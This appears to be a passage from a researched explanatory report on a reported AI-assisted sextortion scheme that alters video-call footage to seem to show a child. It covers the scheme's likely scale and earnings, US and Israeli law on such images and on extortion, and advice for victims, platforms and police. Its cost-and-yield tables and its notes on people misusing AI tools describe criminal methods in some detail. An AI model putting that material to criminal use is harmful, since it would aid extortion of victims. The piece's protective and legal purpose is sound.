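Of the victims, 38.8% had reported to the police, an online safety agency or a website, and another 14.3% had told only friends, family or someone else. 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest preferred not to answer.

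Researchers can use the reporting rate to estimate how many crimes occurred from the number reported. If about four in ten victims report a crime, the true total is roughly two and a half times the reported total. When there are no reports, this calculation gives zero. Low reporting could explain how a crime goes unnoticed, but it is not evidence that the crime is happening.

The absence of reports puts some limit on the number of victims. Suppose that each victim independently has a 1 in 50 chance of making his case public, through the police, a lawyer or a journalist. The chance that no case becomes public is then 82% with ten victims, 13% with a hundred, and less than 1 in 10,000 with 500. The 1 in 50 figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the figure is 1 in 1,000 instead, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 cases becomes public. Police may also hold back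 what they know while they investigate, and six months is a short time for a criminal case.

Earlier victims came forward more often than the lower figure implies. Dozens of men complained to the Israeli police in two months in 2014, and more than 170 people in Singapore reported the obscene letters of 2024, though neither group had to explain a video that seemed to show a child.

### Whether criminals could run it in bulk

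Segal imagined a group that could make a great many calls an hour. Large-scale organised sextortion does exist. FRONTLINE cites Interpol and the International Justice Mission, a charity, as saying that the profits have attracted organised crime in West Africa and Southeast Asia. The charity traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

*The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from crime syndicates in Southeast Asia, conducted between 2022 and 2026. It reports that the syndicates routinely used ChatGPT to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies that fitted the conversation. The syndicates concentrated their workers on the early messages, when a scammer has to win a stranger's trust.

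Segal's scheme has almost no early messages, so the saving that Gressel and colleagues document matters less. A chatbot could still translate the demand into fluent Hebrew and might summarise what a target has posted on LinkedIn. The Indian gangs showed that the calls don't need AI. The insider study covers scams conducted by text and offers no evidence that any syndicate alters recordings of video calls.

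Researching the targets would take much longer than calling them, unless software did the research. At two minutes each, 20,000 calls would take 667 hours, or about a month's work for four people. Spending half an hour researching each of those 20,000 men would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

### How much the calls could earn

Segal guessed that the group would make hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its income would equal the number of calls multiplied by the share of men who answer, the share of those men who then pay, and the average payment. Nobody has published any of these numbers for this scheme, so the table uses figures from other frauds where possible.

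| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who answer (assumed) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Men recorded | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those who pay | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| Average payment | $1,270 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Takings | $1,270 | $15,000 | $360,000 |
| Calls needed to take $300,000 | about 236,000 | 20,000 | about 830 |

The 10% who answer and the 5% who pay in the middle column are pure assumptions. The 1% is close to what the Singapore police first described, one payment among more than 70 reports, although people who report a demand are probably less likely to have paid it. The 24% comes from Chinese court cases in which 78 of 331 targets paid, and it is probably too high because court cases are more likely to include targets who paid. The two lower payments come from the South Carolina prison scheme, where the average loss was about $1,270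 overall and nearly $3,000 among the known victims of one prisoner. The highest payment is the amount the Singapore victim transferred. All the takings are before costs.

Segal's estimate is therefore possible, but the group would need either a very large number of calls or a few victims who each pay a large sum. The Indian hospital owner lost about $160,000, so two victims like him would bring in more than $300,000. However, he had undressed on camera and paid over several weeks.

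A group with money and good AI tools also has more profitable options. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men, two with homes in Israel, for allegedly using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers on calls to company staff. The companies lost more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The smallest individual loss listed in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) was about $2.7 million, several times what Segal thought the whole sextortion scheme might earn.

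The number of calls also affects how long the scheme could stay hidden. To take $300,000 in the high case, the criminals would record about 83 men. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of making his case public, there is a 19% chance that none of them does. In the middle case they would record 2,000 men, and at the same rate somebody would almost certainly have come forward. Even if each man's chance were 1 in 1,000, there is only a 14% chance that all 2,000 would stay silent. The lack of any second report by December fits a few carefully chosen victims, or a scheme that never grew beyond its first attempts, better than the mass market Segal predicted.

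## What American and Israeli law says about the threat

The extortionists threaten to report the man as a sex offender, but if Segal's account is right, he committed no sexual offence by answering the call, because the woman was an adult and he hadn't asked to see her. His legal risk begins when the altered clip arrives on his phone, because American and Israeli law both prohibit some sexual images of children who don't exist. The extortionists commit a crime in either country as soon as they demand money.

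### When an altered adult counts as a minor

American federal statutes still use the term "child pornography" for CSAM. The U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter* defines a minor as anyone under 18 and applies the term to three kinds of sexually explicit image: those made with a real minor, computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and images altered to show an "identifiable minor".

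The clip wasn't made with a real minor, but it may well be indistinguishable from an image that was. The test is whether an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture shows an actual minor, and a fake good enough to convince the man's wife would probably meet it. The definition is stricter about what such a computer image must show, so nudity alone, or a still cropped to the face, might not be enough.

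The clip shows an identifiable minor if the criminals copied a real girl's face, but not if software invented the new face. Prosecutors would not have to prove who the girl is. Using a childhood photograph of the woman herself might also make the clip qualify, because the definition includes a person "whose image as a minor was used" to make the picture. Segal doesn't say where the criminals get the face, and the man has no way to find out.

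### The call and the clip

The U.S. Code's § 2252A punishes people who "knowingly" receive or possess CSAM, or who knowingly access it with intent to view it. The call itself contained no such material, because the criminals altered the recording afterwards. A man who then opens an unexpected message without knowing what it contains also has a good defense against a charge of knowingly receiving CSAM.

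Keeping the clip is riskier, because he has now seen it. He knows the woman was an adult, but a computer image can count as child pornography even if no child was involved. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the minor is prepubescent or under 12. Receiving it carries 5 to 20 years.

The law gives him two defences based on how the clip was made. He can show that everyone who performed in it was an adult, or that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. Both are affirmative defences, so he has to raise and prove them. He must also notify the court at least 14 days before trial and summarise any expert evidence, so he would need the original footage, a witness or a convincing examiner by then. If the criminals used a real girl's face, he can't argue that no actual minor was involved. A lawyer could still try the adult-performer defence, because the text does not expressly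 rule it out.

Another defence, which covers possession but not receipt, applies to a man who had fewer than three images and promptly either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police and gave the police access to them. He must not have kept the images or let anyone except the police see them. If the extortionists send three stills, he cannot use this defence. The statute has no rule for counting a video, although it refers to a film that "contains an image", which suggests that one film could contain several. A man who shows the clip to a friend to ask for advice could also lose the defence.

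### Free speech and children who don't exist

A conviction could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Congress's 1996 ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show a minor. The court reasoned that governments may ban CSAM, even when it isn't obscene, because making it harms real children, and these images involved none. The ruling covered images of young-looking adults as well as computer-generated children. The woman in the clip is an adult made to look young by a computer, so the ruling probably helps the man.

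Congress tried again in 2003 with the narrower "indistinguishable" wording and a revised set of defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child*, the court had explicitly left open only one approach, a ban with a defence for people who could prove that no actual child was involved. The court did not decide whether even that would be constitutional.

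Congress also created an offence for obscene images of minors, section 1466A, which applies even if the minor doesn't exist. An image is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious value. A clip that seems to show a child in a sexual act could easily meet that test. Proof that the woman was an adult would then be less useful as a defence, because prosecutors need only show that the image depicts a minor.

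In August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin limited this offence in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors accused Anderegg of making obscene images of children with an AI image generator and sending some to a minor. The judges threw out the charge of possessing the images, relying on a 1969 ruling that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. They found that in 2002 the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remained. Two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance because AI images had become so realistic.

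The ruling would help a man who keeps the clip at home in one of those three states. It may not protect someone who carries the clip to the office on his phone, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. A right to keep obscene material at home also doesn't include a right to receive it. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, even though the children in them were fictional.

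If the girl's face is real, the man has a weaker free-speech argument. Clifford Mecham put his granddaughters' faces on the bodies of adults in pornographic pictures and videos. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020) because such images can harm a real child's reputation and emotional wellbeing. Two other appeals courts agree that the First Amendment does not protect these images. A fourth court considers them protected speech when no child was abused to make them, though it still upheld a conviction for distributing one. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether a person could keep such images privately at home.

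### What the extortionist has committed in the United States

The most obvious charge falls under the U.S. Code's *§ 875. Interstate communications*, which prohibits sending a threat to damage someone's reputation or accuse him of a crime in order to extort money, even if the accusation is true. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of Pertinent Provisions* confirms that the law covers calls and messages that cross national borders, so it would apply to criminals in the Middle East who threaten a man in New York. Arresting them would still depend on the country where they live.

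Section 873, the federal blackmail offence, is narrower, covering demands for money in exchange for not informing on a violation of federal law. A defence lawyer might argue that an invented violation doesn't count. Prosecutors can avoid that problem by using section 875.

These extortion charges carry short maximum sentences. The clip itself could lead to much longer ones.

| Possible federal offence | Prison term | How well it fits |
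|---|---|---|
| Threatening to accuse someone of a crime, section 875(d) | Up to 2 years | Closely |
| Blackmail, section 873 | Up to 1 year | If he threatens to report a federal crime |
| Distributing CSAM, section 2252A(a)(2) | 5 to 20 years | Unless he proves that the woman was an adult |
| Presenting material as CSAM, section 2252A(a)(3)(B) | 5 to 20 years | Well, if he wants someone to believe that the girl is real |
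| Distributing an altered image of an identifiable minor, section 2252A(a)(7) | Up to 15 years | Only if he used a real girl's face |

The extortionist can use the adult-performer defence too, and he has the original footage to prove it. But the defence does not apply to a charge of presenting material as CSAM, which covers anyone who distributes material in a way meant to make another person believe that it shows an actual minor. The man on the call knows that the clip does not show a minor, so a message sent only to him might not qualify, but sending the clip to his wife or the police almost certainly would. Prosecutors can also use section 1466A. In June 2026 a federal jury convicted a man named Koppenhaver after hearing evidence that he had used an AI website to depict adult celebrities as abused minors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026).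 He had also received images of real children, which made the case much easier to prosecute than one about an altered clip alone.

The newest U.S. federal law on sexual deepfakes, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), probably doesn't cover Segal's scheme. It bans publishing a "digital forgery", a realistic computer-made or altered intimate image of an identifiable person, without that person's consent. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult for extortion carries up to 18 months in prison. The Act would fit a case like that of the Malaysian politicians, whose faces someone had put on naked bodies.

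The Take It Down Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law about people who are themselves nude or engaged in sexual conduct, but the man on the video call is dressed and only watching. The woman is naked, but her face has been replaced. According to C.A. Goldberg's *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, it is unclear whether the Act protects a person whose body appears under someone else's face. The Act also excludes images that already count as child pornography or as obscene images of minors, so the more convincingly a clip appears to show a minor, the less likely the Act is to cover it.

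A threat to report the man to the police might not be a threat to "publish" anything either. Congress left the word undefined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but a man shown clothed may have no right to request removal. The Act also doesn't expressly let victims sue the person who made the fake, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General.

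### Israeli law

Israel punishes this kind of extortion more severely than the United States does. Section 428 of the Penal Law, the Knesset's *חוק העונשין, התשל"ז-1977* (1977), covers threats to a person's reputation, livelihood or privacy made to force him to do something. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, or nine if the victim gives in. The section applies regardless of whether the accusation is true or the extortionist used AI.

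The man's own legal position depends on section 214, which deals with obscene material. In 1998 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, set a maximum sentence of five years for publishing obscene material that shows a minor, "including a simulation of a minor or a drawing of a minor". It also banned possession, with a maximum sentence of one year. The possession clause refers only to the likeness of a minor and does not mention simulations.

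It is arguable whether possessing the altered clip is an offence. The Knesset mentioned simulations in another clause but not in the possession ban, which suggests that the ban is narrower. The ban's purpose also supports a narrow reading. A background note to the Knesset's *הצעת חוק העונשין (תיקון מס' 118)* (2014) explains that legislators added it in response to the growing exploitation of children in pornography, and the clip did not involve a child. A prosecutor could reply that a realistic face is the likeness of a minor, whoever was filmed.

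The 1998 ban does not apply to someone who possesses the material incidentally and in good faith. This exception seems to cover a man who receives the clip from an extortionist, but his possession may be harder to call incidental if he keeps it for months.

In November 2014 the Knesset extended the ban to viewing. Harduf (2020), in *בשם הילד*, calls this Israel's first direct prohibition on merely watching material. The altered clip appears to show the man committing this offence by watching a child. He did not commit it, because the person he watched was an adult.

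The extortionist could be charged with publishing the clip as well as with extortion, because the publishing ban expressly covers simulated minors. But sending a clip privately to one man may not count as publishing it. Harduf treats the meanings of "publication", "possession" and "obscene" as unsettled in this part of the law.

In 2014, the Knesset passed an amendment known as the "video law", which extended Israel's law against sexual harassment to the publication of some sexual images. Kadosh explains in *מרחבים של הסכמה* that it applies to images that focus on a person's sexuality. A nude picture of a man fits that description better than a picture of him at his desk, although a court might accept that a clip of him apparently watching a sexual act also focuses on his sexuality. If the callers stole the woman's footage, she may have a stronger claim than he does.

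Kadosh also describes a privacy offence of photographing someone in a private place without consent. This could apply to recording the call, because a man who answers from home agrees to be seen but may not have agreed to be recorded.

### The indictment of Liran Tadmor

Israeli prosecutors are already using some of these laws against a man accused of blackmail with AI-made images. They charged Liran Tadmor, 44, in the Tel Aviv Magistrate's Court on 26 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *State indicts Tel Aviv man for using AI-generated sexual images for blackmail* reports that he allegedly took many women's photographs from Facebook and Instagram and used AI to make sexual pictures and videos of them. He allegedly called and messaged the women with abuse and degrading sexual remarks, using dozens of phone numbers to hide his identity.

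Prosecutors say that in most cases he threatened to post the fakes and send them to the women's acquaintances unless the women met his demands. He allegedly published some of the fakes. He is also accused of using some women's names and photographs to set up WhatsApp profiles and contact others.

Prosecutors charged Tadmor with extortion, threats, sexual harassment, harassing people by phone or message, and impersonating someone else to defraud. None of these offences is specific to AI. Prosecutors asked the court to keep him in custody until the case ends. The court had not reached a verdict by 28 November.

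Tadmor's case suggests that existing Israeli law is adequate for the extortion in Segal's scheme. But Tadmor allegedly made fake nudes of the women he was threatening, so his case will not settle how the law treats an image of a clothed man beside an adult who looks like a child. Even the harassment charge could rest partly on the sexual remarks.

### Harm before a verdict

The man's best legal arguments may not help him until long after an accusation has harmed him. In Mecham's case, a computer repair technician found the images and told the police, who searched his home and seized several devices. In Anderegg's case, Instagram's parent company reported suspicious images in October 2023, and police later searched his home, his laptop and his phones. The appeals court did not confirm that the possession charge was unconstitutional until almost three years after that report.

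Prosecutors had much more evidence against both men than an altered recording of an unwanted call, and police might treat an extortion victim differently. But officers who receive a convincing clip can't tell immediately that the girl is fake, and they may find another copy on the man's phone. If they keep that phone and a laptop for months, his business could be seriously disrupted even if no one charges him.

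Publicity can be just as harmful. The court in Tel Aviv banned publishing anything that could identify Tadmor's alleged victims, including their occupations, but gave Tadmor no such protection. Ynet published his name, age and city on the day prosecutors filed the charges. An Israeli appeal ruling on law.co.il concerns a man who admitted having about 129 files of obscene material showing minors, and whom the lower court had decided not to convict. The ruling refers to a general rule in favour of publication, even when the accused is a doctor. A wealthy man with a well-known name could therefore suffer lasting damage from a case he goes on to win.

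His wife and his employer can judge him before a verdict and on less proof than a criminal court requires. The company might suspend him just to protect itself. He may decide that paying is safer than relying on a defence he can use only in court.

The extortionist takes a risk if he carries out his threat to go to the police. He would have to give them the clip, which may itself be a serious crime, and they would probably find his demand for money on the man's phone. Sending the clip to the man's wife is also illegal, but it is less likely to start an investigation, because she may be too ashamed or angry to report it.

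## What a target, a platform and the police can do

Segal's main advice is not to answer video calls from unknown numbers. This would stop the scheme he describes, because the criminals need to record the man's face. But a businessman with clients abroad may get calls from unknown numbers every week, some of them important. He can decline the call and send a message asking who it is, or cover the camera with his thumb until he sees who is calling.

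The rest of Segal's advice is less useful. Hanging up quickly gives the criminals less real footage, but callers in India recorded men who hung up within seconds. Segal recommends Cyvore's link checker only for links to private video sessions, and a direct WhatsApp call has no link to check. The checker can flag a site that steals passwords or installs spyware, but it would pass an invitation to a genuine Zoom meeting even if a criminal were waiting in it.

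### Phone settings and public profiles

Since 2023 WhatsApp has offered a setting that silences calls from numbers the user doesn't know. The calls still appear in the app's call list, so the target can decide later whether to respond. He has to switch the setting on, and a caller may get round it by chatting first and persuading him to save the number.

iPhones can detect nudity without sending the picture to Apple. An optional warning for adults, also introduced in 2023, blurs nude pictures and videos that arrive in messages. In 2025 Apple announced that its protections for children would also cover live FaceTime calls. Such a warning spares people an unwanted sight, but it is a weak defence against this scheme. By the time the software has recognised the nudity, the caller may already have a few seconds of the man's face. The FaceTime feature also doesn't cover calls made through WhatsApp.

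Public profiles help criminals choose a victim and find people they can threaten to contact. Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, analysed 23,705 anonymous reports to Scam Survivors, an online community for victims. Of the 4,427 people who specified who made first contact, 81% said the blackmailer did. Connecting on Facebook often gave the blackmailer the names of the victim's family and friends. Edwards and Hollely therefore recommend better privacy controls and suggest that people keep dating profiles separate from their main social media identity.

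Hiding a friends list takes a minute and is worth doing. It protects a prominent man less than it protects most people, because his company's website may name his colleagues and newspapers may have named his wife. It also does nothing about a threat to call the police, because a blackmailer doesn't need the list to contact them.

### What a platform can detect

eSafety, the Australian regulator, expects platforms to scan for language typical of sextortion, look for suspicious patterns in account data, and share what they find with each other. Scanning for language could work where a company can read the messages. Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), a study of reports about minors by an American child-protection charity, found identical threats in several different cases, as if the blackmailers were using a script. But WhatsApp encrypts messages and calls so that the company can't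 read or watch them. Edwards and Hollely conclude that measures against sextortion on such services have to work mainly on users' own devices.

A platform can still spot suspicious accounts by their pattern of calls, without seeing the calls themselves. For example, a new account might ring hundreds of strangers, most of whom hang up within ten seconds. Looking for such patterns would be a promising way to stop the mass market that Segal predicts, but it would probably miss a group that studies one man for a week and calls him once.

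No single company can solve the problem. Instagram was the most common meeting place in the reports to Scam Survivors since the start of 2022, but it accounted for only 23% of them.

### Replying, blocking and telling someone

Official advice varies little between countries. Victims should not pay, should stop replying, and should save the evidence, block the account, report the crime and tell someone they trust. Stay Safe Online's *Sextortion*, a guide from the American non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, recommends saving evidence before blocking the account. The evidence it lists includes threats, usernames, phone numbers, payment requests, and the dates and times of messages.

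National CAC's *Steps to take following financial sextortion* passes on advice for parents from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). It adds that the victim should not delete the blackmailer's profile or messages, because they can help the police. A man who wants to block an account should therefore first check that blocking won't also delete the chat.

The blackmailer learns from every reply that the man is worried and still reading. In the cases Thorn studied, blackmailers set countdowns and threatened to release pictures if the victim left the chat, which gave him no time to ask for help. The main reason to keep replying is a request from the police, as in the Nazareth case, where the woman wrote to the blackmailer with an investigator beside her.

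Telling his wife may be the hardest step for the man Segal describes, but it removes much of the blackmailer's power. She is also more likely to believe him if he tells her within an hour of the call than if he explains after a stranger has sent her the clip.

### What happens to people who pay

There is little evidence about paying blackmailers, especially for adults. Edwards and Hollely had thousands of reports of financial blackmail, with a median demand of $700, but their questionnaire didn't cover whether the victim paid. Cross, Holt and Holt (2025), in *To pay or not to pay*, say that little is known about who loses money when a romance fraud turns into sextortion. *Sextortion*, a review of earlier research, found that giving in often led to more threats, but this finding doesn't provide a rate.

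The clearest figures are for minors. Thorn and NCMEC examined reports from 2020 to 2023, and only 9% of the cases included any information about the effect on the victim. Of those, 38% included a mention of payment, and 27% of the victims who mentioned paying described further demands.

The true figure for all payers could well be higher than 27%. Online platforms submitted 85% of the sextortion reports to NCMEC, and a platform may not know about a second demand or may report the case before one arrives. Thorn also cites Canadian research on adults and minors in which a large majority of payers said the threats continued.

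Digital Forensics, a company that sells help to victims, gives a much higher figure. It says that 40% of those who paid received daily threats afterwards, more than 25% received weekly demands and nearly 25% were harassed several times a day, or about 90% in total. The company has an interest in frightening people, and American authorities are now suing it for deception.

Refusing to pay may be safer than victims fear. Thorn found 1,837 reports that named a platform where the blackmailer threatened to post the images, and only 102 of them, or 5.6%, confirmed that he had distributed any. But many victims report while they are still being threatened, so some images may have come out later. The figure also combines people who paid with people who refused, so it doesn't show how often each group's images were distributed.

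The case against paying is that the criminals keep the clip and can demand more money, and the first payment shows them that the target has money and is afraid. The Jerusalem Post's *J'lem municipality official blackmailed over sexual orientation for years* describes a senior official whose blackmailers threatened to release sexual photographs of him. They first demanded tens of thousands of shekels and took more than two million (about $600,000) over two years. Police arrested three suspects within weeks of a complaint.

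In Segal's scheme, paying could also make the target look guilty. If the clip comes out anyway, people may see the transfer to a stranger as hush money.

### Handling a clip that may be illegal to keep

The usual advice about evidence needs changing when the blackmail material looks like CSAM. eSafety tells victims to take screenshots or screen recordings of messages and profiles, but a screenshot that shows the clip creates another sexual image of an apparent child. The American defence for people who hold fewer than three such images is easy to lose.

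Stay Safe Online warns people not to forward or share sexual images of minors, and advises them to follow instructions from the police or child-protection professionals about preserving them. The advice is meant for cases involving a real child. A man who knows that the girl in the clip was really an adult should still follow it, because the police can't tell from the clip that she was.

He can safely record a good deal without copying the picture:

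- the wording of the threat and the demand
- the account name and phone number
- the payment details
- the time and length of the call in his phone's log

He should not send the clip to his wife, a friend or his company's security staff to ask what they think, or upload it to an online deepfake detector, because doing so gives someone else a copy. He may also have more copies than he realises, since some apps automatically save incoming videos to the phone's photo library, which may then copy them to a cloud account.

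It is less clear whether he should delete the clip. NCMEC advises keeping messages, which preserves evidence of the extortion, but keeping the clip prolongs his possession of it. Deleting it promptly might help him in an American court but could remove his best proof of the threat. He should ask a criminal defence lawyer that day, before he deletes anything or hands over his phone, and should describe the clip rather than send it.

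A lawyer can also arrange the police report, so that the police first hear of the clip from the victim rather than the extortionist. But a man who can't find a lawyer quickly shouldn't wait for weeks, because keeping the clip may weaken his legal position in either country.

### Where to report and how to get a clip removed

In the United States, the FBI's *For-Profit Companies Charging Sextortion Victims for Assistance* lists the main ways to report: the Internet Crime Complaint Center's online form, 1-800-CALL-FBI, a local field office, or the nearest FBI office abroad. NCMEC takes reports about sexual images of minors through its CyberTipline and on 1-800-THE-LOST. In Israel, a victim can call the police on 100 or go to a station, and the National Cyber Directorate gives advice on 119. The 105 hotline is for harm to children. Whichever route he uses, the man should mention the clip and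 ask how to hand it over, without attaching it to a form or message.

A single complaint can lead police to other victims. An Israeli investigation of three young men began when a man from the Jerusalem area reported an attempt to blackmail him. Police then traced "quite a few victims" and an incident from late 2024, according to a source close to the investigation quoted by The Jerusalem Post. In the reported AI scheme, a second complaint would be even more useful because it would give police another clip to compare.

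The best-known removal services don't fit this clip well. StopNCII, a free service for adults, makes a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on the user's device, and participating platforms use it to block matching copies. It is for people who appear in the intimate image themselves, but the man in this clip is dressed and only watching. NCMEC's Take It Down works similarly for people who were under 18 in the image. The man was an adult and the girl doesn't exist, so there may be nobody who can properly use it.

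If the extortionist posts the clip, the man should report it as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the platform and to NCMEC, which can help get images removed. American platforms must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, so they have a strong reason to act. He should tell them where the post is, not send them a copy of the video.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accepts complaints about platforms that fail to remove an intimate image within the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains the procedure. However, the Act may not cover the man on the video call.

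If a blackmailer sends a video to a target's wife, no service can remove it from her phone. Thorn found that when blackmailers leaked images, they tended to send them to the victim's friends and family, even if they had threatened to show the whole world. Talking to those people early may therefore help a target more than a removal request.

### What accounts and payments can reveal

The man can give the police a financial lead without paying, because the demand usually includes where to send the money. In the reports to Scam Survivors that included a payment method, 74% of blackmailers asked for Western Union. Those demands came with a payee's name and location, though the payee could be a go-between or use a false name. Since the start of 2022, Western Union's share has been 26%, the same as PayPal's, and blackmailers have used a wider range of payment apps and gift cards.

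eSafety says blackmailers receive and move money through accounts that belong to earlier victims. Police who trace a payment may therefore find another victim rather than a blackmailer, but he may have messages from the same group.

Anyone can follow Bitcoin payments between addresses on its public ledger, without first identifying a suspect. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) used the ledger to study bulk sextortion emails from 2018 and 2019. It estimated that the emails brought in between $1.30 million and $1.35 million, 88.3% of which went to a single linked group of addresses. One operation therefore probably received most of the money, even if victims saw many different senders' names.

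The ledger doesn't contain people's names, so police usually need the money to reach a cryptocurrency exchange that has checked its customer's identity and will cooperate. Edwards and Hollely add that tracing would help in only a small share of the cases they studied, because few of those blackmailers asked for cryptocurrency. Tracing could matter more for prominent targets, since the emails to officials in Singapore and South Korea demanded cryptocurrency.

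A man who has already paid should immediately tell his bank or payment company, which can sometimes stop a recent transfer, but rarely after the criminals have withdrawn the money.

### Companies that charge victims for help

A victim who searches the internet for help may find companies that exploit him. The FBI warns that some charge very high fees for services such as sending the blackmailer a legal-sounding letter that has no legal force. One young victim paid a company $2,000 and declined to buy more. The company then told him the blackmailer wanted $5,000, and he paid the company another $3,200. The FBI had limited reports that such companies were directly or indirectly involved in the sextortion itself.

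In October 2026 the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation, an Ohio company, and a federal court temporarily stopped it from doing business. The agency alleges that the company collected at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *FTC*). Its first package cost between $1,499 and $20,000 and supposedly included tracking down the blackmailer. The FTC says staff invented chat transcripts and reused saved map coordinates, usually in Nigeria or the Philippines. The company did not respond to Smalley's request for comment, and the court has not decided the case.

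The alleged sales script resembles the blackmail. Staff told servicemen that they could face dishonourable discharge, warned married men that the blackmailer might contact their wives and in-laws, and said that blocking the blackmailer was "the last thing you want to do". Digital Forensics' *Sextortion Helpline* likewise tells victims to keep the conversation open and not to block anyone until after the investigation. Yet the FTC alleges that the company's staff routinely blocked the blackmailer through the victim's account settings, which victims could have done themselves for free.

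The FBI's warning signs include a request for advance payment, a contract, pressure to decide quickly and advice not to go to the police. A reputable law firm may also ask for a contract and advance payment, so these two signs alone are weak evidence. A firm that contacts the victim first or advises against going to the police is much more suspicious.

### The risk of suicide

Several people in the cases described earlier killed themselves after blackmail, including Jared Johns, whose blackmailers used a false story about a minor. Most research on the harm concerns children. *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (2025) cites a review of 12 studies that found effects ranging from anxiety and shame to self-harm and suicide. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Teen Sextortion Victim Payments* cites an NCMEC figure of at least 20 suicides linked to the sextortion of minors in 2022 and 2023.

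Among the reports to NCMEC that described the effect on the victim, one in six mentioned thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The other victims were not necessarily well, because many people don't mention their state of mind when they report a crime. Thorn also cites a news account of a boy whose blackmailers told him that he would be "labeled a pedophile" and that his parents would stop loving him. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* notes that research on adult victims remains limited, so nobody can say how much an accusation involving a child adds to the risk for a grown man, but it would be sensible to assume that it adds a lot.

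A wife or friend who hears about the threat should stay with the man if he seems desperate, and leave questions about the call for later. In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988 at any hour. In Israel, the emotional support line ERAN is available on 1201, and the rape crisis centres run a line for men on 1203. Men can call the centres' line even if they haven't been physically assaulted, because the Association of Rape Crisis Centers in Israel counts sextortion and AI-made sexual images as online sexual violence.
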